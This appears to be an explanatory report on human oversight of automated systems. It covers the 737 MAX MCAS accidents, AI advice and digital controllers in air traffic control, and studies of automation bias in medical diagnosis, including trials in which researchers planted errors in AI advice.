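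The next day, a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. They countered the first two nose-down movements with the trim switches, then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from operating. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

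The pilots' manuals and training did not mention MCAS, and the pilots had no procedure for a false angle-of-attack reading, according to FlightGlobal's report on the Indonesian investigation. They also may not have known about the trouble on the previous flight, because its crew had not recorded the continuous stick shaker or their use of the cutout switches in the aircraft's log. The Indonesian investigators list this omission among nine contributing factors, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

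On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, and its reading rose to 74.5 degrees. MCAS moved the nose down twice. The pilots discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, which stopped MCAS, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two short nose-up inputs from the electric trim, which suggests the crew had turned the electric trim back on. MCAS then moved the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

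### The assumption that pilots would respond

Boeing had considered that MCAS might operate when it should not, and classed the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", partly because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and respond promptly. The NTSB lists four assumptions that Boeing drew from FAA guidance and used for all its models. These assumptions look too optimistic given what happened on the three flights.

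| Boeing's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise an unwanted movement and can counter it with the normal controls | Lion Air 610's crew countered more than 20 movements, but the last few only partly |
| Countering the failure takes no exceptional skill or strength | Ethiopian 302's crew had to keep pulling on the column after the cutout |
| Pilots immediately re-trim to remove the extra force | Ethiopian 302's captain only partly reversed the first movement |
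| Pilots follow the emergency procedure they have memorised | None of the three crews started it at the first movement |

The memorised procedure was for a "runaway stabiliser" and included using the cutout switches. Boeing had tested in a simulator whether pilots could handle the stabiliser movement, but the test reproduced only the movement and its direct effects. In the real failures, the false sensor reading also set off the stick shaker and warnings that speed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. These warnings pointed to other procedures. The crew that landed safely worked through three checklists, including those for unreliable airspeed and differing altitude readings.

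In effect, Boeing measured how often pilots caught the fault under easier conditions than crews would face, then relied on that rate in the safety assessment. The number of warnings mattered as well as the time available, because each warning gave the pilots another possible problem to investigate. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses.

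The NTSB's seven recommendations, all to the FAA, go beyond MCAS. The NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that could accompany a failure, and to require the same of the manufacturers of other US-certified airliners. It also asked for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilots and for cockpit tools that direct pilots to the most urgent action. It compared the MAX crews' situation with that of the crew of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after a series of failure messages that did not help the crew identify the underlying problem.

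### Whether disclosure would have been enough

Lion Air's two flights suggest that pilots could survive the fault without knowing about MCAS, while Ethiopian 302 suggests that they could crash despite having the information. After the first accident, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual that described the effects of a false sensor reading and included instructions to use the cutout switches and leave them in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. In comments on the Ethiopian investigation, the NTSB noted that Boeing had given MCAS information to all MAX operators four months before the second crash.

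However, giving information to an airline does not ensure that its pilots can use it in an emergency. The Ethiopian crew identified the right switches but had to act while the stick shaker was operating and the aircraft was pulling nose-down. Some of the guidance may have misled them. The captain tried twice to engage the autopilot at 400 feet. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* notes that Boeing's new bulletin implied the sensor problem would arise only in manual flight. Another manual recommended using automation to reduce workload.

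Disclosure of MCAS would probably have helped Lion Air 610 most. Its crew kept control through more than 20 nose-down movements, so they had several minutes to diagnose the problem and could then have used the cutout switches. If they had read a description of MCAS, they could also have understood why the movements stopped when they extended the flaps. But pilots who have read about a system in a manual still have to recognise it among the warnings. A full entry in the aircraft's log might have helped just as much, because the crew would have known which fault they had and what had worked the day before.

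An instructor had told the pilot flying Asiana 214 about the autothrottle exception, but he had never been shown it in a simulator session. For rare failures, overseers need to practice with the failure as it will appear in the cockpit, and they need a design that leaves them enough time to use what they know.

### The return to service and trust

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020 but required a redesigned MCAS that compares both sensors and does not operate if they disagree substantially. The new version moves the stabiliser only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. Pilots also had to practise MCAS failures in a simulator, whereas those moving from the previous 737 had originally needed only a short computer course. The European regulator cleared the MAX in January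 2021 and also allowed crews to silence a stick shaker that had activated in error, so that it would not distract them.

Most of these changes reduced what the pilots had to catch, so even a crew that had forgotten the training would now face a much less dangerous failure.

The clearest public sign that the accidents damaged pilots' trust is legal action, though a survey would be better evidence. The Southwest Airlines Pilots Association sued Boeing in October 2019, claiming that the company had misled pilots about the MAX and seeking compensation for lost pay. The case is therefore better evidence of the union's view of Boeing's conduct than of its members' confidence in the repaired aircraft.

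### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system often absorbs the blame for a failure over which they had little control. The term refers to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the human operator's expense. One of her examples is Air France 447. Elish accepts that operators make mistakes, but she says the public still holds them responsible even after much of the control has moved to the machine and its designers.

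Asiana 214 partly fits this pattern, since the NTSB named only the crew's failures as the probable cause and listed the design's complexity as a contributing factor. Many other 777 pilots shared the crew's misunderstanding, so disciplining three pilots would have left the rest at risk of the same mistake.

There is still a good case for holding the Asiana crew responsible. They did not need to understand the autothrottle to see that the aircraft was slow, and pushing the thrust levers forward at 500 feet would have been enough to land safely. Cox argues that the crew should have corrected the aircraft's path and speed first, regardless of why the autothrottle had stopped controlling speed. AOPA reports that the NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said after the hearing that "the human must be the boss." If a confusing mode excused pilots from responsibility, airlines would lose one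 of the main reasons for keeping them in the cockpit.

The principle is harder to apply to Lion Air 610. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, that crew had causal power, because the cutout switches would have stopped MCAS, but poor epistemic access, because nobody had told them the system existed. The Asiana crew had both the controls and an accurate speed display. Ethiopian 302 falls between the two, since its crew had more information but a much heavier physical task than Boeing had assumed.

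The Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations treat the pilots very differently. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's KNKT states that it is not intended to imply blame, but it examines the crew's actions alongside Boeing's design, the certification of MCAS and the airline's maintenance. According to Flightradar24, Ethiopia's report concentrates on Boeing's design, certification and training material and does not address crew actions. The NTSB (2022) published its own comments, which focus mainly on human factors, because the Ethiopian agency had left them out of its final report. France's investigation agency, the BEA (2023), had also asked for a fuller analysis of the crew's performance.

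In its comments, the NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause, but argued that the Ethiopian crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures that existed at the time. Even if that is true, it is weak support for the original design, because a safe design has to allow for crews who respond imperfectly. But if an investigation does not examine what the pilots did and why, other airlines cannot learn from it what to practise.

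The Indonesian report attributes part of the accident to poor manual handling, checklist use and communication in the cockpit, and adds that the same weaknesses had appeared in the pilots' training. On that evidence, some of the responsibility shifts from the crew to the airline, which had records of the problem before the flight.

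## AI advice and explanations for air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, typically five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically in Europe's upper airspace. Two aircraft are in conflict if they are on course to come closer than this. The controller has to notice the conflict, preferably several minutes ahead, and instruct at least one of the pilots to change heading, level or speed. According to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, current tools at its Maastricht control centre only detect conflicts. Researchers are now testing AI that also proposes solutions and, in some cases, sends the instructions itself.

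Most conflicts have several safe solutions. A controller can turn the first aircraft behind the second, turn the second behind the first, or move one of them to another level. A controller who rejects a machine's advice may therefore choose something just as safe, so a rejection is not necessarily an error. The earlier formula for combined error fits this task poorly because it assumes only two possible answers. The main experiments have measured whether controllers accept the advice, and they provide much less evidence about whether controllers would catch bad advice.

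### What the advice looks like

In a simulator used by the EU-funded MAHALO project, an AI agent handled routine traffic and, when it detected a conflict, advised a new heading for one of the two aircraft. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues compared three ways of displaying this advice. The simplest was a line along the proposed heading. The second added a diagram with green rings for speed and red zones for headings to avoid. The third also included a written explanation, which stated how close the two aircraft would come to each other if the controller followed the advice.

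Controllers could carry out the advice as given or change it first, for example by adding five degrees to the turn. The passing distance was a concrete detail they could judge, since they have their own views about how much room to leave.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

A controller might reject advice because it is poor or because it comes from a machine. In *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think*, Hilburn, Westin and Borst (2014) held the quality of the advice constant. Sixteen controllers first solved conflicts by hand in a simulator. In a later simulation, they received advice that they believed came from an automated aid. Half of it was their own earlier solutions, replayed in disguise, and the other half was adequate but different solutions from other participants.

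The controllers accepted their own solutions more often than other people's, agreed with them more and responded to them faster. But they still rejected 61 of the 256 replays of their own solutions (23.8%), according to *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's description of the follow-up project.

Controllers probably did not reject these solutions for poor quality, because each controller had earlier chosen the same solution. They may distrust machines, but TU Delft suggests that they may instead be inconsistent over time, or dislike advice from any source, including a colleague. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to present some of the replays as a colleague's advice.

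In the later MAHALO project, controllers faced the same conflict six times, and most of them varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and how much room they left. A replay of an earlier solution would therefore often have differed from what the controller wanted to do on the day. The 23.8% is best read as an upper limit on how often distrust of the machine led these controllers to reject their own solutions, and the true figure could be far lower.

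An air traffic service that introduces an AI adviser should expect its controllers to reject some advice, even if it suits them perfectly. If managers treat every rejection as a fault, they will pressure controllers to accept advice they would otherwise have checked.

### How MAHALO built its models

MAHALO set out to build the kind of machine that the replay experiment had only simulated, one that learns a controller's habits. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the aim was a system "trained by the individual operator" that could tell the operator what it had learnt. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the partnership that funded the project, states that the system learned from controllers' performance, strategies and physiological data, but the personal models in the final experiments were much simpler than that.

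Thirty-four controllers in Italy and Sweden took part. Each first solved 36 conflicts by hand, with six scenarios repeated six times. In every scenario, two aircraft at the same level would collide unless the controller acted. The researchers rotated the airspace to make the repeats hard to recognise.

The researchers then trained a neural network to match images of the conflicts with categories of solution, such as turning aircraft A by 11 to 15 degrees. This had worked for individual novices in an earlier experiment, with the best predictions for those who solved conflicts consistently. But 36 solutions were too few to train a reliable network for each controller, so the researchers instead built a personal model from patterns in how each person had solved the repeated conflicts. Each model was based on only six solutions to a given conflict.

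The network did work for a group model, which represented the controllers' shared preferences. The Italian version learned from 720 solutions and the Swedish version from 1,296, including the Italian ones. A third model did not use preferences. It searched for the best solution by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to improve a score. The score was higher when aircraft stayed separated and close to their planned routes.

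MAHALO therefore tested advice that resembled a controller's habits, but not an AI system that had learned those habits by itself. Such a system would need a far longer record of how each controller works, which employers could misuse just as they could misuse records of overrides.

### Personal, group and optimised advice

Four to six weeks later, the same controllers returned for the main experiment. Each did 18 runs, one for every combination of two conflicts, three models and three displays. After the researchers excluded two people with faulty data, 18 controllers remained in Italy and 14 in Sweden. The Swedish controllers could reject advice, while the Italians could only carry it out or modify it, so "acceptance" had a slightly different meaning in each country.

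| Simulation | Passing distance in the optimised advice | Advice with the highest agreement ratings | Advice usually accepted unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, conflict A | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised | Optimised |
| Italy, conflict B | 7.7 nautical miles | No consistent difference | No significant difference |
| Sweden, conflict A | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised | Personal |
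| Sweden, conflict B | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group | Personal and group |

Personal advice did well in Sweden, but Italian controllers preferred optimised advice in conflict A. The optimised advice differed greatly between the countries. In Italy, it came about 20 seconds into the run and proposed a small turn with a fairly tight passing distance. In Sweden, it came after more than a minute and a half and left over ten miles between the aircraft. Swedish controllers may have preferred personal advice partly because the optimised advice they saw was late and wasteful.

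Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable and easier to work with. That is stronger than their results support, because the Italian participants preferred optimised advice and the personal models were improvised. Only two of the follow-up comparisons between kinds of advice showed a significant difference in acceptance.

The effects on workload were even weaker. Ratings differed significantly in only one of the four cases, conflict B in Italy, where they rose as the advice became less personal, but did not differ significantly between any two kinds of advice. Response times also differed in only one case, conflict A in Sweden, where controllers responded faster to personal advice than to group advice.

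According to CORDIS, the project's research question included the effect on trust. The published experiment measured acceptance, agreement, understanding, workload, response time, similarity to the controller's own solution and changes to the passing distance. None of these measures trust directly, because a controller can agree with a particular turn without trusting the system that proposed it, and can prefer a different turn even while trusting the system.

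Personalisation may also weaken oversight. Advice that copies a controller's habits will copy any bad ones too, and the controller will find these hard to notice. The advice is also less useful as a second opinion if it cannot differ from the controller's own judgement.

### What the explanations changed

The MAHALO researchers expected controllers to respond more favourably to advice when the display explained more. The display had no significant overall effect on any of their measures. If anything, acceptance and agreement were sometimes highest for the plain line, the least explanatory display.

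In one of the four cases, conflict B in Italy, the effect of the display depended on the kind of advice. Fuller explanations raised agreement with group advice but lowered it for personal and optimised advice. Explanations did not clearly improve controllers' ratings of their own understanding. At least some advice left little room for improvement, since an experienced controller can usually see why someone would turn one aircraft behind another. With only the plain line, the middle half of Swedish ratings for personal advice already lay between 5 and 6 on a six-point scale.

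In a later analysis, the researchers divided the controllers by how close their usual passing distance was to the one in the optimised advice. For conflict B in Italy, with the written explanation, the median change to the passing distance was zero in the closer group and 2.57 nautical miles in the other. In Sweden, the medians were 1.05 and 3.24 nautical miles. Perhaps the explanation showed controllers that the advice left more or less room than they wanted, and they corrected it.

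This evidence is only suggestive. The two groups also differed in the same direction with the simpler displays, though not significantly, so the written explanation may have contributed little. In addition, seven measures, four cases and three displays make 84 possible tests, of which about four would appear significant by chance. Eleven were significant, and one of those contradicted the general pattern.

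MAHALO therefore gives no good evidence that explanations changed what controllers accepted or made them feel better about the advice. The passing distance seems to have mattered more than how the display presented it. Westin and colleagues sensibly argue that designers should aim for understanding rather than agreement, because a good explanation of unsuitable advice ought to make controllers reject it. Their experiment cannot show whether explanations make controllers reject dangerous advice, since it did not measure how often controllers caught such advice.

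### A digital controller that shares the work

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) ran the LOKI project from April 2022 to March 2026 with partners including the German and Austrian air traffic services and an international association of controllers, according to *LOKI* (Bruder, 2024). One result was DIRC, the Digital Interactive Reliable Controller, which can control some of the aircraft in a sector while a human controls the rest. This gives it more independence than an adviser has under the levels of AI defined by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency.

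Two people normally share a busy sector in Europe. The radar controller instructs the pilots, and the planner coordinates flights with neighbouring sectors. Air traffic services are short of staff, so DLR wants one person to be able to do both jobs with help from its DIRC system. DIRC can detect and resolve conflicts and coordinate handovers to other sectors. The person has to watch its interface on a second screen next to the radar display.

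*Vergleich verschiedener Degradierungsverfahren hoher Automatisierungsstufen in der Flugsicherung* (Diedrich, 2026), a student thesis at DLR, describes how control of an aircraft returns from the automated system DIRC to the human. The human can take back an aircraft immediately at any time. DIRC can also return one, along with the reason, when the situation requires urgent action. In an earlier DLR survey, users gave the highest priority to getting aircraft back in conflicts, and wanted this to happen automatically if DIRC failed to find a solution.

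The human would then receive the hardest cases with the least time to solve them. Diedrich asked experts to assess different handover procedures. He recommends a countdown before the transfer and returning both aircraft in a conflict together, because a controller who has only one of them cannot freely choose which to turn. The experts saw no advantage in letting the human and DIRC control the same aircraft jointly. These are judgements about prototypes, and researchers would still need a simulator experiment to measure how quickly controllers can take over.

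### The claim of 25% more traffic

DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) reports that human and digital controllers together managed up to 25% more traffic than a sector's current maximum in simulations. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* attributes the figure to exercises with European controllers, who "safely and efficiently" handled up to 125% of declared capacity, the most traffic that an air traffic service allows in a sector.

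Neither announcement gives the number of controllers, the length of the runs or the measure of safety. Neither mentions a comparison with two humans at the same load, or a run in which DIRC made a mistake. It is also unclear from "up to" how often the controllers managed the highest load. The figure shows that DLR considers the concept promising, but it is not enough to justify raising a sector's limit.

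DLR has published more detail about an earlier simulation without DIRC. *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency* (Hunger, Böhm and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of controllers with individual controllers who had six support tools. Among other things, these tools drew attention to urgent aircraft, proposed conflict-free routes and automatically accepted some requests from neighbouring sectors. The researchers found no harm to safety or efficiency when controllers worked alone at 80% of the maximum declared capacity. They tested only normal conditions and recommended further work on abnormal ones.

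*The Impact of Single Controller Operation vs. Dual-Operator Setups on Workload* (Hunger and Materne, 2025) describes a simulation in which twelve controllers worked both alone and in pairs, at two traffic levels above 80% of the maximum. Their workload ratings did not differ significantly between the two arrangements, but with only twelve people, this is weak evidence that the workload was the same. The controllers took significantly longer to answer the prompts for those ratings when they worked alone, which suggests that working alone may have left them with less attention to spare, perhaps without their noticing.

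### What is left to monitor

Suppose a sector's limit is 40 aircraft an hour with two human controllers. At 125% of that limit, one human and DIRC would handle 50 aircraft an hour. If DIRC controlled 30 of them, the human would control 20 and monitor the other 30. If DIRC then failed, the human would be responsible for all 50, which is 10 more than the normal limit for two people.

The human could monitor DIRC's aircraft closely, but this would use up much of the time DIRC was supposed to save. Or they could concentrate on their own aircraft and rely on DIRC to hand back the others when necessary. The second arrangement probably makes the extra traffic possible, but it depends on DIRC detecting its own failures. If DIRC missed a conflict, it would not hand the aircraft back. The attention account of complacency suggests that the human would look at DIRC's aircraft less and less often as long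 as nothing went wrong.

A second controller offers some protection against such omissions. Hunger and colleagues acknowledge that a controller working alone has nobody else watching for critical situations, and they cite a lone controller's workload as one cause of the Überlingen collision. In Skitka's study, pairs of students did no better than individuals, but they had not trained as a team. To find out how much protection is lost by removing the second human controller, DLR would need to plant DIRC errors in the simulator at full load.

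Eurocontrol plans to divide the work differently with ARGOS, its future system at Maastricht. According to Diedrich, ARGOS would only advise in complex traffic. In an intermediate mode, it would send simple instructions to aircraft after the controller agreed. It would control aircraft without supervision only when both traffic was light, such as at night, and every aircraft could receive instructions by data link. Its solutions are meant to keep aircraft safely apart for a set time after an unexpected event, such as a pilot not carrying out an instruction within two minutes, so that a controller can take over.

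This seems a safer way to introduce automation. It does not require a person to watch a system that rarely fails, and it gives up control when the sector is quiet enough for one person to manage. But it does less to relieve the staff shortage, which is worst when traffic is heavy.

### Testing AI beside real traffic

In Britain, Project Bluebird is developing AI agents that could control air traffic independently. Its partners are the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which runs most of the country's air traffic control. In the magazine Aerospace America, Karp and Iannotta describe a "shadow" trial planned for 2026. An agent would receive live information about flights over England and send instructions to simulated copies of the aircraft. Human controllers would direct the real ones, and the researchers would compare the results. Data would flow only out of the operations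 room, so the agent could not affect a real flight.

In preparatory tests with recorded traffic, an AI agent controlled a sector between 20,000 and 30,000 feet above London while human controllers directed the sector above it. The controllers then commented on the agent's performance and pointed out unrealistic features of the simulation, such as a sector with the wrong shape. The Turing Institute called the results promising.

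The simulation must be realistic because the simulated aircraft stop matching the real ones as soon as the agent and the human give different instructions. From then on, the researchers have to predict what the real aircraft would have done if they had followed the agent's instructions, including how fast they would have climbed and how the wind would have affected them. Errors in these predictions could make the agent look better or worse than it is.

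A shadow trial can help establish how often an agent makes mistakes, which a safety case needs. It cannot measure how well people oversee the agent, because the human controllers do not depend on it and so are not tempted to relax their attention or follow wrong advice. Marc Thomas, who leads NATS's work on the simulated airspace, told Karp and Iannotta that a digital controller could support human controllers' decisions in the medium term. That use would need a separate test of how people respond to the agent's advice.

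Bluebird's simulation technology is already used for a more limited purpose. NATS (2026) reports that in autumn 2025 it used a platform based on this research to assess applicants for controller training.

### Controllers' experience with automation already in use

Cindy Hendrikse, a former air traffic services officer in Johannesburg, surveyed controllers for a doctorate in aviation law at the University of Cape Town. In an article on allAfrica, she reports complacency, over-reliance on automation and declining manual skills. When automated systems failed, controllers' workload increased, sometimes when they were out of practice at working without automation. Most respondents also had to improvise procedures because their systems did not work together. Hendrikse links these workarounds to incidents in which aircraft came too close to each other.

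Although her research began with concerns about South Africa, the respondents also came from the United States, Canada, Europe, the UK, New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates. The article does not give their number or explain how she selected them, so it cannot show how common these problems are in any one country. The findings also depend on what controllers reported about themselves and their workplaces, and a survey cannot measure how much skill they have lost, even if they may notice that they feel out of practice.

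A rise in South African aviation accidents and incidents partly prompted Hendrikse's work. General aviation accidents, which mostly involve private and other non-airline flights, rose by 69% in 2021–2022 compared with the previous year. This is weak evidence against automation in control centres, because there was less flying in the previous year due to the pandemic, and many general aviation accidents have nothing to do with air traffic control.

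Her respondents said that they did not trust AI to do their work, yet none of them knew how their own operations already used it. Their distrust therefore seems to be more about AI that might replace them than about the tools they already use, and it would not necessarily make them check those tools. DLR found that trust depends partly on training, gradual introduction and clear information about what an AI system can and cannot do. Employers can provide that information, starting with a list of the tools that use AI, before anyone designs a better explanation for the radar display.

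## AI advice and explanations in medical diagnosis

Medical experiments can directly measure how often people catch bad advice, which the air traffic control studies did not do. Hospitals keep X-rays, scans and tissue samples from past patients, and later tests have often confirmed the diagnosis. Researchers can show doctors these old cases alongside advice known to be wrong, and count how many doctors follow it. This puts no patients at risk, because the doctors' answers do not affect treatment.

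In medicine, the correct answer is sometimes disputed. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives the example of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. One diagnostic criterion is that abnormal plasma cells make up at least 10% of the cells in the bone marrow, but experienced specialists disagree about which borderline cells to count. A program trained on one specialist's labels learns that specialist's version of the standard. If a doctor then disagrees with the program, a researcher might record a difference of opinion as an error. Studies that deliberately plant wrong advice are therefore most informative when no competent doctor could defend that advice.

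### Wrong ratings on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Each image came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

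| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the least experienced, but were still wrong more than half the time. The last column is roughly a catch rate, but may be slightly too low because a radiologist could reject the suggested rating and then choose a different wrong one.

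The radiologists departed from about a fifth of the correct suggestions, which would be a very high false override rate for a reliable system. Some of those departures may have occurred because BI-RADS leaves room for judgement.

The experiment did not include unaided readings, so the gap between the two columns reflects both the harm from wrong suggestions and the help from right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the ratings had no consequences for patients. The results show that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists at every level, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

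*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23% when they saw the AI's marks. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the exact size of each change is uncertain, but the AI's false alarms clearly changed the judgement of the least experienced group.

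Doctors also miss findings that the AI does not flag. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Such misses are omission errors, like those made by Skitka's students. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so it too provides little evidence of how often this happens in practice.

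Physicians show some of this deference to human advice too. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. If the finding holds more widely, hospitals that want to reduce automation bias should also look at how staff treat a senior colleague's opinion.

### Heat maps and biased advice

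Regulators have called for AI models to explain their outputs so that doctors can spot mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help them do so. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and test results, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

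The participants first diagnosed two cases without AI, with an average accuracy of 73.0%. They then saw six cases with AI advice, which came from a standard model in three cases and from a model that the researchers had trained to be biased in the other three. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. About half of the participants also saw a heat map, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model.

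Advice from the standard model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. Advice from the biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to biased advice, and this difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Heat maps may still partly offset the harm from biased advice, but even a 7.2-point improvement would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

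This test favoured explanations, because the heat maps displayed the flaw. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of patients over 80. A clinician who noticed that a model was diagnosing pneumonia from a patient's bones would have had good reason to ignore it. Jabbour told them that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". A heat map shows where a model found its evidence but not what it concluded from that area. Ribs also overlap the lungs on a chest X-ray, so a coloured rib may look like a coloured patch of lung.

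Heat maps add little even when the AI is generally helpful. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons worked through these conditions in sequence, so practice may account for part of the first increase.

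### Anchoring and time pressure in pathology

Advice can influence a person's judgement even if they do not accept it outright. One way this happens is through anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to information one has already seen, such as a number on a screen. The pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which AI advice overturned some initially correct judgements, also measured anchoring.

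The 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, and two weeks later they estimated it again with an AI estimate on the screen. The researchers used a real AI system, which was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others. They modelled each expert's final answer as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × AI estimate

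If *w* is 0, the expert ignores the AI, and if *w* is 1, the expert adopts its answer. Rosbach and colleagues fitted the two weights to the data and got 0.55 for the expert's own estimate and 0.44 for the AI's.

Suppose an expert would have estimated that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, and the AI displays 40%. With *w* at 0.44, the expert's final estimate is about 29%. The difference can affect treatment because one method of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If the true figure is 20%, the expert has made an error because of the AI's answer, despite rejecting it. The laboratory may then test a sample that contains too little tumour DNA and wrongly report that a mutation is absent.

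Moving towards the AI's estimate is often sensible, since the average of two independent estimates tends to be more accurate than either. In this study, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they were not under time pressure. But they had difficulty knowing when to move, and also shifted towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, although by less than when it was better.

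The AI improved the average estimate, but the results look less favourable if each estimate counts only as above or below 25%, the threshold that decides whether a sample is suitable for the test. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts moved their estimate to the same side of the threshold as the AI's. These changes corrected 29 errors and introduced 38.

Rosbach and colleagues calculated their 7% rate of automation bias by dividing the 38 harmful switches by all 560 assessments. That total includes assessments in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the chance that wrong advice would overturn a correct judgement was higher than 7%. However, some experts might have changed their minds even without the advice, just as air traffic controllers solved the same conflict differently on different occasions. The researchers would have needed a group that repeated the task without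 AI to find out how many.

For half the images, the experts had only ten seconds. There were 19 harmful switches both with and without the time limit. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 points with the limit and 19 without it, but with so few cases this difference could be chance. The evidence that the experts relied more on the AI when hurried is stronger. The weight they gave its estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and a separate measure of reliance also increased significantly. Pathologists normally feel time pressure because of the number of samples waiting, so a countdown on each image may not reproduce it well.

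Experts with more experience relied less on the AI. Experts who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, and confidence was generally higher with the AI than without it. An overseer's confidence after seeing the advice is therefore a poor sign that they have checked it. Every expert saw explanations, including marked cells and example images, alongside the AI's estimates, so the study cannot show whether the explanations reduced or increased the bias.

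### Language models as diagnostic advisers

A language model can discuss a whole case, including the patient's history, and suggest a diagnosis in fluent prose. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

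Newer models have since replaced GPT-4, but a better model would not necessarily close this gap, because the physicians already had access to one that outscored them. They may have asked it the wrong questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, though the trial did not test either explanation. The trial does show that people can fail to benefit from good advice, a problem that a hospital would miss if it worried only about over-reliance.

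*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They received six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. One group saw its normal suggestions. For the other group, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

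Training and the choice of whether to ask for advice were not enough to protect these physicians. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course might still have helped somewhat, as naming the errors did for Skitka's students.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warnings shown during diagnosis. In it, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, but three of its recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The score was based on ratings from three language models from other families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

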